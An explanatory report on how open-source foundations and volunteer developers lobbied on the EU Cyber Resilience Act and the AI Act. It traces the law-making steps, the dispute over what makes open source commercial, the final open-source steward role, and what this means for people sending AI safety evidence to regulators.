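# How volunteer open-source communities influenced EU digital rules, and what that means for AI safety input

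## How does the EU make software rules, and what is an open-source community?

The European Union (EU) regulates the safety of software much as it regulates the safety of toys and lifts, by setting requirements for products and making whoever sells them responsible for meeting those requirements. Two laws from 2024 take this approach. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA) sets cybersecurity duties for hardware and software sold in the EU. The AI Act, amended in 2026, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Between 2022 and 2024, open-source foundations, volunteer developers and companies that depend on open-source code lobbied on both laws, and both ended up treating open source specially. Readers need to know how open-source code is made and where outsiders can give input while the EU writes a law to judge how far the lobbying caused this, and whether people worried about harm from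 AI could do something similar.

### The people behind a small library

Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. Much of it consists of libraries, which are pieces of code that run as part of other programs.

A programmer might write a small library for their own use that converts dates written in different styles into one standard format, then put it online. As its maintainer, they decide which changes go in, publish new releases and fix reported faults, unpaid, in the evenings. Strangers send corrections, most of them only once. A couple of regular contributors work on the library in paid hours, because their employers use it and would rather fix a bug in the library itself than maintain a private fix for years. Other companies build the library into a thermostat or a hospital's booking system without telling the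 maintainer, since the licence does not require them to.

If many people come to depend on the library, a foundation may take it in. Foundations are non-profit organisations that host open-source projects and give them legal and financial support, for instance by paying for servers or running a process for security reports. Mike Bursell, who co-chairs the cyber policy working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives Sigstore as an example of a project OpenSSF might support in this way. He expects that only some projects will ever have such backing. The others make up the "long tail" of very many small projects, often with one or two maintainers, that no foundation represents.

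"The open-source community" is a loose name for all of these people, and it has no membership list or elected leaders. A foundation can speak for the projects it hosts, but the date library's maintainer has no representative in Brussels and may well not know that one could be useful.

### What the CE mark assumes

A manufacturer puts the letters CE on a phone charger to state that the charger meets EU product rules. No central EU body issues the mark. According to the European Commission's *Manufacturers* page, the manufacturer works out which rules apply, tests the product against them, prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and adds the mark. For riskier products, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the work first. National authorities can inspect afterwards, and the manufacturer must keep the paperwork for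 at least ten years.

The rules depend on each product having a manufacturer. The European Union's *CE marking* guide defines the manufacturer as anyone who makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under their own name. The manufacturer is responsible for the entire product, including parts that others supplied, so the thermostat company is responsible for the date library inside its thermostat. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's summary of the Commission's handbook on product rules, describes a new section on this responsibility, under which the maker of the final product must foresee the risks of the software in it.

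The arrangement works for ordinary components because a manufacturer can pass the burden up the supply chain. A firm that buys temperature sensors, for example, can make test reports a condition of the order. But a manufacturer that uses the date library places no order, so it can't set such a condition. Bursell says maintainers and contributors have no obligation, "legal or moral", to help manufacturers, even if they receive legal letters.

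Other assumptions in EU product law also don't fit open-source software. The CE mark covers a product as it was when it went on the market, but a library may change every week, and anyone may publish an altered copy. Manufacturers recover the cost of assessment through sales, which the maintainer doesn't have. If forty people wrote parts of the code, it is not obvious which of them counts as the manufacturer.

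Product law can cover free software, because a free app that makes money from users' personal data is a commercial product. The CRA's definition of a manufacturer, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*, covers people who market a product under their own name "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". Whether the law applies to a supplier depends instead on whether the supply happens "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the final text, charging more for technical support than it costs to provide can count as commercial, and so can accepting donations that exceed the costs of the software, unless there is no intention of making a profit. Where to draw this line for open source became the main dispute over the CRA. The legislators also created a category with lighter obligations, the open-source steward, for organisations that support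 such software without being its manufacturer.

### Who can speak before the vote

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. It starts with a call for evidence, a document that describes a problem and outlines options. The European Commission's *Planning and proposing law* explains that anyone may reply in any of 24 languages through a website called Have Your Say. The date library's maintainer therefore has the same formal right to reply as Microsoft.

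Replies to Commission consultations come mostly from organisations. In early 2026 the European Commission asked how it should improve its own law-making, and its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) reports 288 submissions, including 100 from business associations, 65 from NGOs, 22 from companies and 29 from EU citizens. Law-making procedure is a dry subject, so these figures may understate public interest in consultations, but a call about software security is unlikely to attract many citizens either.

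In the same document, the Commission responded to complaints about repetitive requests by changing its consultation rules. It will try to consult the public only once on each initiative, and when it runs other consultations alongside a public questionnaire, it may shorten the questionnaire period from the standard twelve weeks to as few as six. The Good Lobby (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the change weakens the twelve-week standard and does nothing about the underrepresentation of civil society. Volunteers will have fewer requests to answer, but a group that misses the one request may not get another before the proposal appears.

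When the Commission expects a proposal to have significant effects, it writes an impact assessment comparing the options' economic, social and environmental consequences. Officials may also hold workshops and consult chosen groups, so it helps a group to be known to the responsible unit. An independent Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment, and in principle the Commission needs the board's positive opinion before going ahead. Officials who have never met an open-source maintainer are unlikely to consider the burden on maintainers at this stage.

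The finished proposal goes to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. Both can amend it, and both must agree on the same text. In Parliament, the committee responsible for the subject appoints a rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the rapporteur drafts the committee's report and speaks for Parliament on the proposal. Other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow it. These are the people lobbyists most want to meet. Their names are public, their committees normally debate in public, and they can propose wording that someone else drafted.

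The full Parliament usually keeps the committee's version. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 187 negotiating mandates that committees adopted at first reading between 2019 and 2024. Members challenged 20 of them before the full Parliament, and none of the challenges succeeded. An outsider who waits until the plenary debate is therefore probably too late to influence the mandate.

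The Council is harder for outsiders to access. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes two layers of preparation: a working party of national experts handles technical questions, and Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, handles political ones. Outsiders reach both mainly through national ministries, which favours those with contacts in several capitals.

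Neither the European Parliament nor the Council studies the effects of its own amendments. The European Commission, which has its own proposals to defend, complains that Parliament has stopped doing such assessments and that the Council never did any. An amendment that changes a whole sector's legal position can therefore pass with no official estimate of its consequences, which gives anyone who can supply a credible estimate considerable room to influence the outcome.

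Parliament, Council and Commission then settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. According to Del Monte, the negotiators work from a document with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise as it develops. Staff deal with technical points in parallel meetings. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. Its negotiators must report back to their committee, but the EU's judges found that this does not make up for the lack of transparency, since detailed and uniform minutes do not exist. There were 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 term, and the legislators adopted 86% of proposals at first reading. In theory, the full Parliament can still amend a deal, but few members want to reopen negotiations with the Council. Outsiders have their best chance of influencing the text before Parliament and Council settle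 their negotiating mandates; after that, they depend on someone in the negotiations.

### Who can speak after the vote

Three kinds of document fill in details that adopted laws leave open. The first is guidance, in which the Commission explains how it reads a law. The Commission published draft guidance on the CRA on 3 March 2026 and invited public comment, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The final version, which runs to more than 80 pages, followed on 27 July. Guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively, as the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out. But lawyers expect the authorities that police the market to follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

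Harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request, carry more weight because a manufacturer that follows one is presumed to have made a product that meets the law. Most companies will prefer this to arguing their own case. Standards bodies such as ETSI, one of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, write the drafts in committees and later open them to comment. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of an open-source licence. Its summary *EU AI Act and CRA* describes its work with ETSI on the CRA standards. Seventeen drafts for particular product types reached public review in August 2026.

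Codes of practice under the AI Act set out ways for AI developers to meet their duties under the law. The Commission invites outside groups to help with these codes, and OSI took part in the one on transparency at the Commission's invitation.

### Open weights, and what counts as AI safety input

The AI Act is at its core a product law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk for AI systems, from nine banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The heaviest of these duties concern systemic risk, the law's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

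"Open" means something different for these models. Training a model on large amounts of data produces a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, but the developer may keep the training data and code secret, and the licence may restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in 2023, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a condition that no open-source licence could contain.

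Open-source software and open-weight models also differ in who can repair them. A programmer who finds a fault in the date library can read the faulty line and rewrite it, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Outsiders can train a downloaded model further and change its behaviour, for better or worse, but they cannot repeat the original training without the data and code. Volunteers also cannot afford the computing needed to train a leading model, so the developers of large open-weight models are mostly companies, even where volunteers build the tools around them.

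People who publish open code or open weights cannot take back the copies others have made. The legislators took this into account when they banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, what a provider must do after someone bypasses the safeguards depends partly on how it released the system. The recitals give open-source releases as the example.

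AI safety input means evidence and demands about preventing harm from AI, including severe harm, that people send to those who write and apply the rules. For example, a researcher might send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, a test result showing that a model helps a novice attack a power grid. Another example is a call for independent testing, made in a comment on a draft code of practice. The sender can be an academic, a charity or an AI company, though AI companies have a financial interest in the outcome.

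### Both laws from proposal to December 2026

The two laws were negotiated at almost the same time, and their trilogues ended little more than a week apart. The AI Act took over three years to get from proposal to entry into force, while its amendment took eight months. The Commission submitted the amendment on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the regulation was in force by 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026 (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). EU legislators gave late standards as one reason for the change.

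| Date | Law | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | AI Act | Commission proposes the law |
| 15 September 2022 | CRA | Commission proposes the law |
| 6 December 2022 | AI Act | Council agrees its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | AI Act | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 19 July 2023 | CRA | Council and Parliament's industry committee each agree a position |
| 30 November 2023 | CRA | Trilogue deal |
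| 9 December 2023 | AI Act | Trilogue deal |
| 12 March 2024 | CRA | Parliament approves the deal |
| 13 March 2024 | AI Act | Parliament approves the deal |
| 21 May 2024 | AI Act | Council adopts the law |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act | Entry into force |
| 10 October 2024 | CRA | Council adopts the law |
| 10 December 2024 | CRA | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | First eight bans apply |
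| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose AI models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | AI Act | Commission proposes the amendment |
| 3 March 2026 | CRA | Commission publishes draft guidance |
| 7 May 2026 | AI Act | Trilogue deal on the amendment |
| 11 June 2026 | CRA | Rules on notifying assessment bodies apply |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | AI Act | Parliament, then Council, approve the amendment |
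| 27 July 2026 | Both | CRA guidance appears; AI Act amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Most other rules apply, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 11 September 2026 | CRA | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents begins |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Ninth ban applies (non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material); generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output |
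| 11 December 2026 | CRA | Deadline for member states to have enough assessment bodies |
| *2 August 2027* | AI Act | National test environments ("sandboxes") due; moved from 2 August 2026 |
| *2 December 2027* | AI Act | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply; moved from 2 August 2026 |
| *11 December 2027* | CRA | Main duties apply |
| *2 August 2028* | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply; moved from 2 August 2027 |

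## Why did the draft Cyber Resilience Act alarm open-source developers, and what did they do?

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed security requirements for almost every product that connects to a device or network, including software downloaded separately. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) cites attacks such as WannaCry, which used a flaw in Windows to hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017. The open-source organisations that responded supported the aim, and some already did most of what the Commission wanted. They were alarmed because it was unclear who would have to prove that free software met the requirements, and the draft could be read as giving that duty to the people who wrote the software.

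### How a support contract could make a maintainer a manufacturer

The Commission dealt with open source in recital 10. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which explain the articles but create no rights or duties. According to recital 10, the law should not cover open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". The Commission gave examples of what might count as commercial: charging for the product or for technical support, running a platform through which the manufacturer makes money from other services, and using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software.

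The draft's articles did not repeat the exemption or define "commercial activity", as Kolkman (2022) pointed out in *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem*, written for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. Giving software away did not by itself exempt it, because the draft, like the final law, also covered products supplied free of charge.

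Suppose the maintainer of the date library from the previous section publishes it and earns nothing. Recital 10 protects them. Then the thermostat company offers €2,000 a year for quick answers to its engineers' questions, and the maintainer accepts. Selling support is one of the Commission's examples of commercial activity. If it makes the whole project commercial, every free download would count as supply on the EU market. The maintainer would be the library's manufacturer, because they developed it and market it under their own name. They would have to assess its risks, write technical documentation, handle vulnerabilities as the law prescribes, declare that the library conforms and add a CE mark, and an authority could fine them if they didn't.

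Donations were a harder case because recital 10 did not mention them. In *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, a Dutch non-profit that writes internet infrastructure software, looked for an answer in the Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the handbook, supply is commercial if it happens in a "business related context". Officials judge this case by case, considering how regular the supply is, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists normally doesn't count, but successful open-source projects rarely publish only occasionally. Aertsen gave the example of BIND, a program for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Its developers had been publishing it for some 40 years. A project that relied on donations and released new versions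 every month could not be sure of the exemption.

Paid contributions raised similar doubts. Kolkman asked whether a developer who took a small fee for adding one feature was engaged in commercial activity, and found no answer in the draft. OpenForum Europe's *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023), a submission from a Brussels think tank on open technology, added that volunteers, contractors and support companies often work on the same program. Whoever published the program might become liable for code written by people they had no authority over.

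The Commission had written only that commercial activity "might be characterized" by things like paid support, so an authority or court could have read the recital more generously. But a small project could hardly afford to test that reading, and Aertsen thought it unreasonable to expect the open-source movement to settle the meaning through lawsuits.

The Commission proposed stricter checks for "critical" products, such as operating systems and firewalls, which it divided into two classes. Makers of products in the higher class would always need an outside assessor, while makers of products in the lower class could assess themselves only if they followed a suitable standard. Aertsen expected almost all of NLnet Labs' software to count as critical. Its staff were nearly all programmers and researchers, with no lawyers or compliance specialists. The Commission wanted assessors to charge small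 and medium-sized enterprises less, but many open-source projects are not legal entities, so it was unclear what an assessor should charge them.

Kolkman also worried that websites such as GitHub, where developers publish code, might count as distributors and have to check that each product carried a CE mark before offering it. Another article of the draft Act allowed unfinished software on the market only for a limited testing period, but open-source projects usually leave every early version online.

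### Autumn 2022 to January 2023: the first objections

Kolkman's article appeared on 24 October 2022, less than six weeks after the proposal. He wanted the law's articles themselves to exclude open-source software distributed on a not-for-profit basis, but agreed that the law should cover companies that sell products containing it. Aertsen was looking for allies at the same time. In slides for RIPE 85, a meeting of network operators, NLnet Labs said it had more questions than answers and asked people with similar concerns to get in touch.

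In November he published a longer analysis that named the rapporteur, Nicola Danti, and the shadow rapporteurs. He urged readers to contact them, the Commission or their own governments. The post reached companies as well as volunteers. At a conference in 2024, a Nokia employee responsible for open source said he had first read about the CRA in that post, and that industry had not been well organised on the subject either.

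Two detailed submissions followed in January 2023. OpenForum Europe sent one on 23 January with the support of OSI, three associations of open-source businesses, and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. It asked the Commission to move the exemption from the recital into an article, replace "should" with "shall", and state that selling technical support does not make publishing the software commercial. If legislators preferred a larger redesign, it suggested making the CE mark optional for software, exempting open source because anyone can inspect it, placing the duties on someone other than manufacturers and distributors, or starting with a few product categories.

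The other submission, *The Cyber Resilience Act*, came from NLnet Labs, CZ.NIC, ISC and NetDEF, four non-profits whose software helps run the internet. They said that most of the proposed rules on handling vulnerabilities had long been their standard practice. They worried that the cost of proving this would come out of their budget for handling vulnerabilities.

They also argued that the exemption would reward projects for refusing income that could pay for maintenance. Volunteers alone cannot maintain such software for decades, and grant-makers prefer new features to routine maintenance, so some projects sell support to pay for that work. Under recital 10, a team of exhausted volunteers could stay exempt by refusing such income, while a team with a modest way to pay its engineers would take on the full duties. Some teams with income might switch to selling closed software to cover the costs.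 Others might give up or merge, leaving network operators with fewer independent programs to choose from. Operators often run several at once so that a single fault cannot stop everything.

This was a forecast by organisations with a direct interest in the outcome, but the imbalance they described was real. Aertsen reported about 2,000 installations of one NLnet Labs routing program and 1,400 networks using another, while fewer than ten of these users paid towards developing the programs. Developers with so few paying users could not easily pass on the cost of an audit.

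The four organisations suggested that legislators exempt all open source, narrow the meaning of "commercial activity", or exempt projects that meet extra security conditions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) instead proposed excluding everything that happens before commercial deployment, and exempting anyone who was not "a direct commercial beneficiary of deployment" from responsibility for the CE mark. It later quoted this proposal in *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!*. In early 2023, the groups agreed on what was wrong with recital 10 but proposed different replacements.

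### The FOSDEM panel of February 2023

FOSDEM is a free conference in Brussels that thousands of open-source developers attend each winter. In 2023 it devoted nearly two hours on its main stage to the CRA and a planned directive on liability for defective products. According to Vandepoel and Aertsen's programme, *How regulating software for the European market could impact FOSS*, NLnet Labs shared the session with Red Hat, a large open-source company. Benjamin Bögel, one of the officials behind the CRA, presented the proposal. Red Hat provided the moderator and one panellist. The other panellists were an official from the Commission's open-source office, a policy manager from the trade association DigitalEurope, and Aertsen.

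Bögel told the audience that the law would probably not affect most of them. He said the Commission had left out non-commercial open source because regulating people who make no profit from a product would be unfair and might make them stop developing it. Large commercial projects would be covered. He promised guidance on which projects the law would cover, and he encouraged listeners with concerns to contact members of Parliament and national authorities.

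The argument worked well for hobbyists and for large companies, but NLnet Labs was neither. It gave its software away and used the income from selling support to maintain it. Bögel and his critics agreed that unpaid developers deserved protection, so the dispute was about organisations with some income.

The developers had missed the drafting, but they could still reach Parliament before it took a position. Bögel said on the panel that national experts in the Council were meeting every second Wednesday to discuss the text, while Parliament had not begun and was still deciding which committees would handle it.

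### April to November 2023: letters and meetings

On 17 April 2023 the campaigners appealed directly to the legislators. Despite its title, *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (Harris, 2023) was addressed to members of Parliament and representatives in the Council. The Eclipse Foundation (2023) counted twelve signatories, including itself. The published list has thirteen entries because it includes the Finnish centre COSS twice.

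| Type of organisation | Signatories of the April 2023 letter |
|---|---|
| Foundations and other non-profits that host, preserve or promote open source | Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, The Document Foundation, OW2, Software Heritage Foundation, OSI |
| Business associations | APELL (Europe), CNLL (France), ESOP (Portugal), OSBA (Germany) |
| Policy and competence centres | OpenForum Europe, COSS (Finland) |

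The signatories wrote that open source made up more than 70% of the software in digital products in Europe, and that the EU was about to regulate it without consulting its developers in depth. They asked legislators to recognise how open source differs from other software, to consult the community during the negotiations, to allow for its varied ways of working and to set up a permanent dialogue. They did not propose wording for the law, but ended the letter by offering to send a delegation at once.

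Legislators were working on the wording by then. On 26 April, nine days after the letter, Melchior and two other members of Parliament, Sandro Gozi and Svenja Hahn, tabled an amendment to recital 10 in the internal market committee (Melchior, 2023, *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*). The timing alone is not evidence that the letter prompted the amendment.

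On 25 July, six days after the Council and Parliament's industry committee had agreed their positions, the organisations behind the website-building programs WordPress, Joomla, Drupal and TYPO3 also sent a letter. TYPO3's *Open Letter on the Significance of Free and Open Source Software* (2023) describes arrangements that the word "commercial" fits badly. A volunteer might improve a program at home and then use it at work. A non-profit association that sold nothing might be the official vendor of a program written by volunteers, and help pay for its development. The four groups invited Commission officials to a seminar in Brussels. They also endorsed earlier comments by NLnet Labs and OSI, and by GitHub, DigitalEurope and the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which put volunteers' associations and large industry bodies on the same side on this issue.

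Even critics of the draft did not expect it to cover every open-source project. Debian is a volunteer project that produces a complete operating system. At its annual conference in September, ilu (2023) told developers in *EU Legislation BoF* that Debian would be exempt because it was strictly non-commercial. The CRA could still affect many of the projects whose code Debian uses, and services built on Debian.

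That same month, shortly before the trilogue negotiations, a group of European open-source organisations sent a second open letter proposing changes to the text. According to the Eclipse Foundation's (2023) summary, without improvements the law would leave small European companies with fewer open-source projects to use and give large corporations more control over the rest. Even legislators with no interest in software development could understand this argument about competition.

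Much of the campaign took place outside the letters. OpenForum Europe coordinated a group that met regularly throughout 2023 to follow the law's progress and explain the problems to EU institutions. According to the Open Source Initiative, many of its affiliated organisations spoke to the Commission, Parliament and Council, and many of the people involved also gave up time and travelled to meet in person.

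The legislators reached their deal on 30 November, and most campaigners were relieved. OSI judged that the final text dealt with almost all the risks it had identified for individual developers and foundations. The Python Software Foundation saw a better understanding of how open source works. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many software projects, called the result mostly good news for volunteers and far better than most people there could have imagined at the end of the summer. Debian still had concerns about very small businesses that use open-source software, and OSI thought those businesses would need guidance from the Commission.

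### Whose job was it to make contact?

The campaigners started after the Commission published its proposal, and they disagreed with its officials about why they had not been involved sooner. Simon Phipps of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) blamed the Commission in *Why the European Commission must consult the Open Source communities*. He found no open-source community or foundation among the groups consulted for the impact assessment, although SMEs had received targeted outreach. By his account, when someone at the FOSDEM panel asked the officials why they had not consulted the community earlier, they replied that it was the community's responsibility to find published consultations and take part.

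The Commission's records support what Phipps said about the list. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) lists nine groups, including software manufacturers, trade associations, consumer organisations, academics and hackers who test security, but not open-source developers or foundations. The public consultation ran from 16 March to 25 May 2022 and received 167 responses according to the annex, or 176 according to the proposal itself. Nearly two thirds came from companies and business associations, and 45 of the 59 companies were large. About thirteen responses came from EU citizens and about four from non-governmental organisations.

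The Commission sorted responses by type of sender, so an open-source company would appear as a company, and these figures don't show that nobody from open source replied. Phipps argued that the categories had no place for people who make economically important things outside a company or a job, and that open-source businesses could not be relied on to speak for them.

The Commission did reach out to SMEs, but with less success than he suggested. Officials presented their plans to the Digital SME Alliance and to a joint conference of the European pump, valve and compressor industries. Fourteen SMEs answered the public consultation, and 19 of the 223 participants in two workshops represented SMEs. The Commission admitted that substantial input had been "very difficult" to get. Similar outreach to open source might also have produced little, but a few phone calls to large foundations would have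 taken much less work than finding thousands of small firms.

According to NLnet Labs, CZ.NIC, ISC and NetDEF, the assessment's main report mentioned open source only once, and not in connection with the law's effect on it. An annex stated that open source could in principle be divided into a commercial and a non-commercial market. The four organisations traced this claim to a single paper by a researcher at a company that sells closed-source software. Recital 10 depended on the same division, and the people who could have explained its problems had not been involved in the assessment.

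Stéfane Fermigier, a French open-source entrepreneur, made a more serious accusation in *Lost in Legislation* (2024). He wrote that the responsible officials had refused to answer numerous meeting requests from open-source businesses, stayed away from a workshop on open source that other Commission officials organised in late 2022, and left the Commission's own open-source office out of the law-making. In his view, officials who then blamed a disorganised community were avoiding responsibility.

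Bögel had given a milder account of the Commission's side on stage in 2023, saying that it always tries hard to reach everyone a law might affect, but that mostly large companies have the resources to engage. This explains why the responses were so one-sided, but it is also a good reason to seek out people without such resources. Fermigier is the only source for the claim that the requests went unanswered. The Commission's consultation annex dates from September 2022, so it can't show what happened afterwards.

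Fermigier says the CRA's extension to general software caught people off guard because the Act at first seemed to concern only connected devices. In the officials' defence, a developer who had read the questionnaire for the public consultation in spring 2022 could have seen the danger, since one of the policy options listed for rating covered all software. Respondents gave that option the highest score. But few developers follow Commission questionnaires, and a law affecting most of the software in Europe should not depend on whether a developer happens to read one.

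### What the campaigners learned

Aertsen spent 17 months on the CRA, having started with no knowledge of EU law-making. In February 2024 he wrote in *What I learned in Brussels* (Aertsen, 2024) that the community had been too late. He compared the campaign to chasing a train that had already left, which took far more effort than boarding at the station. He later added that the Commission could also have consulted the community in time. He advised developers to talk to Parliament more, since its members were the easiest to reach, and said that people with no experience of EU policy could still make a difference.

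He did not think the next campaign would necessarily go as well. "We got lucky on this one", he wrote, and he wanted either a different EU process for digital laws or better ways for the community to take part. At FOSDEM 2024, the Nokia employee also credited luck, along with the many people in the community who had pushed in the same direction. A digital-rights campaigner there called the outcome a happy coincidence and regretted that civil society had been slow to mobilise. All of them took part in the debate, so their accounts are hardly independent, but campaigners usually have little reason to play down their own success.

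That year the conference gave EU policy its own room. Bögel came back to explain the agreed law, and about 70 people joined a workshop where Commission staff collected fears, hopes and suggestions for applying it. Legislators and developers still expected different things of each other. A parliamentary adviser told the audience to get organised, get involved early and name a single contact person. Aertsen thought this could not work for open source, because developers do not organise as an industry does. He warned that policymakers who find the community neatly organised are probably hearing only from its industry part.

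One maintainer tested this by asking everyone whose presence was connected with paid work to raise a hand. He concluded from the response that the people who do the work could not represent it in that room. He had about two hours a month for open source, less than he would need just to read the law.

The campaign also strained the organisations that ran it. OSI called the effort developers and foundations made in 2023 "not sustainable" and said the Commission would have to accommodate them in future. It also asked officials to consult the communities again when writing guidance on the new law, rather than rely only on outside consultants.

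## What changed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and who caused it?

Under the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), maintainers and foundations with a little income had reason to fear the full duties of a manufacturer. Under the final Act, most of them have light duties or none. The legislators kept the Commission's principle that the Act covers only commercial supply, but they explained much more carefully what makes open source commercial. They also added several provisions.

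The open-source steward was probably not in the positions that the Council and Parliament's industry committee agreed on 19 July 2023. The Dutch programmer Bert Hubert commented on the drafts during the negotiations in *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* (2023). He links some wording to the Council's text or to that of Parliament's internal market committee, but he links the steward only to "newer versions". Dirk-Willem van Gulik's article for the Apache Software Foundation, *Update on EU Software Regulation*, also presents the steward as a result of talks after the summer.

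| Subject | Proposal, September 2022 | Drafts in negotiation, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes open source commercial | Examples include charging for the product or for support, and earning money from other services through it (recital 10) | Council text: some typical open-source practices need not be commercial by themselves | Monetisation by the manufacturer; regular releases and outside funding do not decide the matter (recitals 15 and 18) |
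| Organisations that support projects | No special category | Newer versions: a steward with a long list of security tasks | A steward with light duties (recital 19, Articles 3(14) and 24) |
| Fines for stewards | No such category | None | None (Article 64(10)(b)) |
| Voluntary security attestation | None | Possible standards for attestations by developers or users | The Commission may set up programmes (Article 25) |
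| Fixes that manufacturers write for other people's components | No duty to share | Council and internal market committee: pass them to the author | Report the flaw and share the fix (Article 13(6)) |
| Self-assessment of "important" products, called "critical" in the proposal | Lower class only with a suitable standard; higher class never | Hubert mentions no change | Always possible for open source if the technical documentation is public (Article 32(5)) |

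The proposal listed activities that might be commercial. Under Recital 18 of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the test is instead whether the manufacturer monetises the software, regardless of how its development was funded. Software developed by a non-profit is not commercial if the non-profit spends everything it earns after costs on its non-profit aims. According to the *FAQ item index* from Sorena, a compliance vendor, the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 applied this exemption even to non-profits that earn money directly from their software, for example through search-engine partnerships. The exemption does not cover a freelance maintainer with the same income.

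The campaigners did not get the open-source exemption moved from the recitals, which create no rights, into the articles. OpenForum Europe requested this in January 2023. In March, GitHub (2023), the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, asked for an exemption in Article 2, which sets the law's scope, but the final Article 2 doesn't contain one. The articles define open-source software and limit the law to commercial supply, but the explanation of what counts as commercial for open source is still in the recitals.

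### A maintainer, a foundation and a company

Recital 18 puts the date library from the earlier sections outside the law if its maintainer earns nothing from it. This holds however often new versions appear, and even if the thermostat company's engineers contribute code. Donations don't change this as long as the maintainer isn't trying to make a profit. The maintainer can't become a steward either, because only legal persons, such as companies and associations, can take that role.

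The €2,000 support contract is harder to classify because support sold above cost can be commercial. In Sorena's reading of the March draft guidance, selling support separately does not by itself put freely downloadable software on the market, but an edition available only with a paid contract is on the market. Linklaters' summary of the same draft lists paid support among the ways to monetise free software. The two summaries are compatible if the test is whether users must pay to get the software.

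According to the magazine Open Source For You, under the final guidance of 27 July 2026 a project does not become commercial by accepting voluntary donations, sponsorship or public funding, but it does if it sells an enterprise edition or if users effectively have to donate to get essential updates. The maintainer can therefore probably sell quick answers to the thermostat company without becoming a manufacturer, although a court could disagree.

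The thermostat company has the duties instead. Before using the library, the company must check it with a level of care that depends on the risk, for instance by looking at the library's history of security updates and searching public vulnerability databases. If the company finds a flaw, it must report it to the maintainer, who has no duty to reply. The company must also fix its own product and share any fix it has written.

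A foundation that takes in the library becomes its steward if it gives the library sustained support and ensures its viability, and if the library is intended for commercial activities. Recital 19 treats the library as intended for commercial activities if manufacturers regularly contribute code or money to keep it going. OSADL, an association for open source in industry, names the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as very probable stewards in *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*

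Under Article 24, the foundation must document a cybersecurity policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and cooperate with authorities that ask. To the extent that it helps develop the library, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It must also report severe incidents affecting the servers it provides for development. If the foundation fails to comply, an authority can order corrections but cannot fine it. The foundation is not allowed to put a CE mark on the library. OpenSSF's playbook for stewards reduces the policy duty to a public policy and a process for reporting vulnerabilities.

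Large foundations mostly have such documents already, but the law doesn't quite fit how they work. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025), written for the Eclipse Foundation, points out that legislators assumed a steward imposes a policy on its projects. Many projects actually write their own policies, and the foundation provides coordination and servers.

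The third case is a company that builds a scheduling program on top of the date library. It sells an enterprise edition and gives away a community edition with fewer features. The company is clearly the manufacturer of the enterprise edition, but whether it can also be the steward of the community edition depends on which language version of the Act one reads.

The Act's English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer". In an article for LinuxFr.org (2026), the open-source entrepreneur Stéfane Fermigier compared this with the French text, which says "autre que le fabricant" (other than *the* manufacturer). He reads the English as barring a company that manufactures one product from being the steward of any other. He takes "le fabricant" to mean the manufacturer of the supported product, so a French reader could conclude that a company may hold both roles, but not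 for the same product. All 24 language versions have equal legal force.

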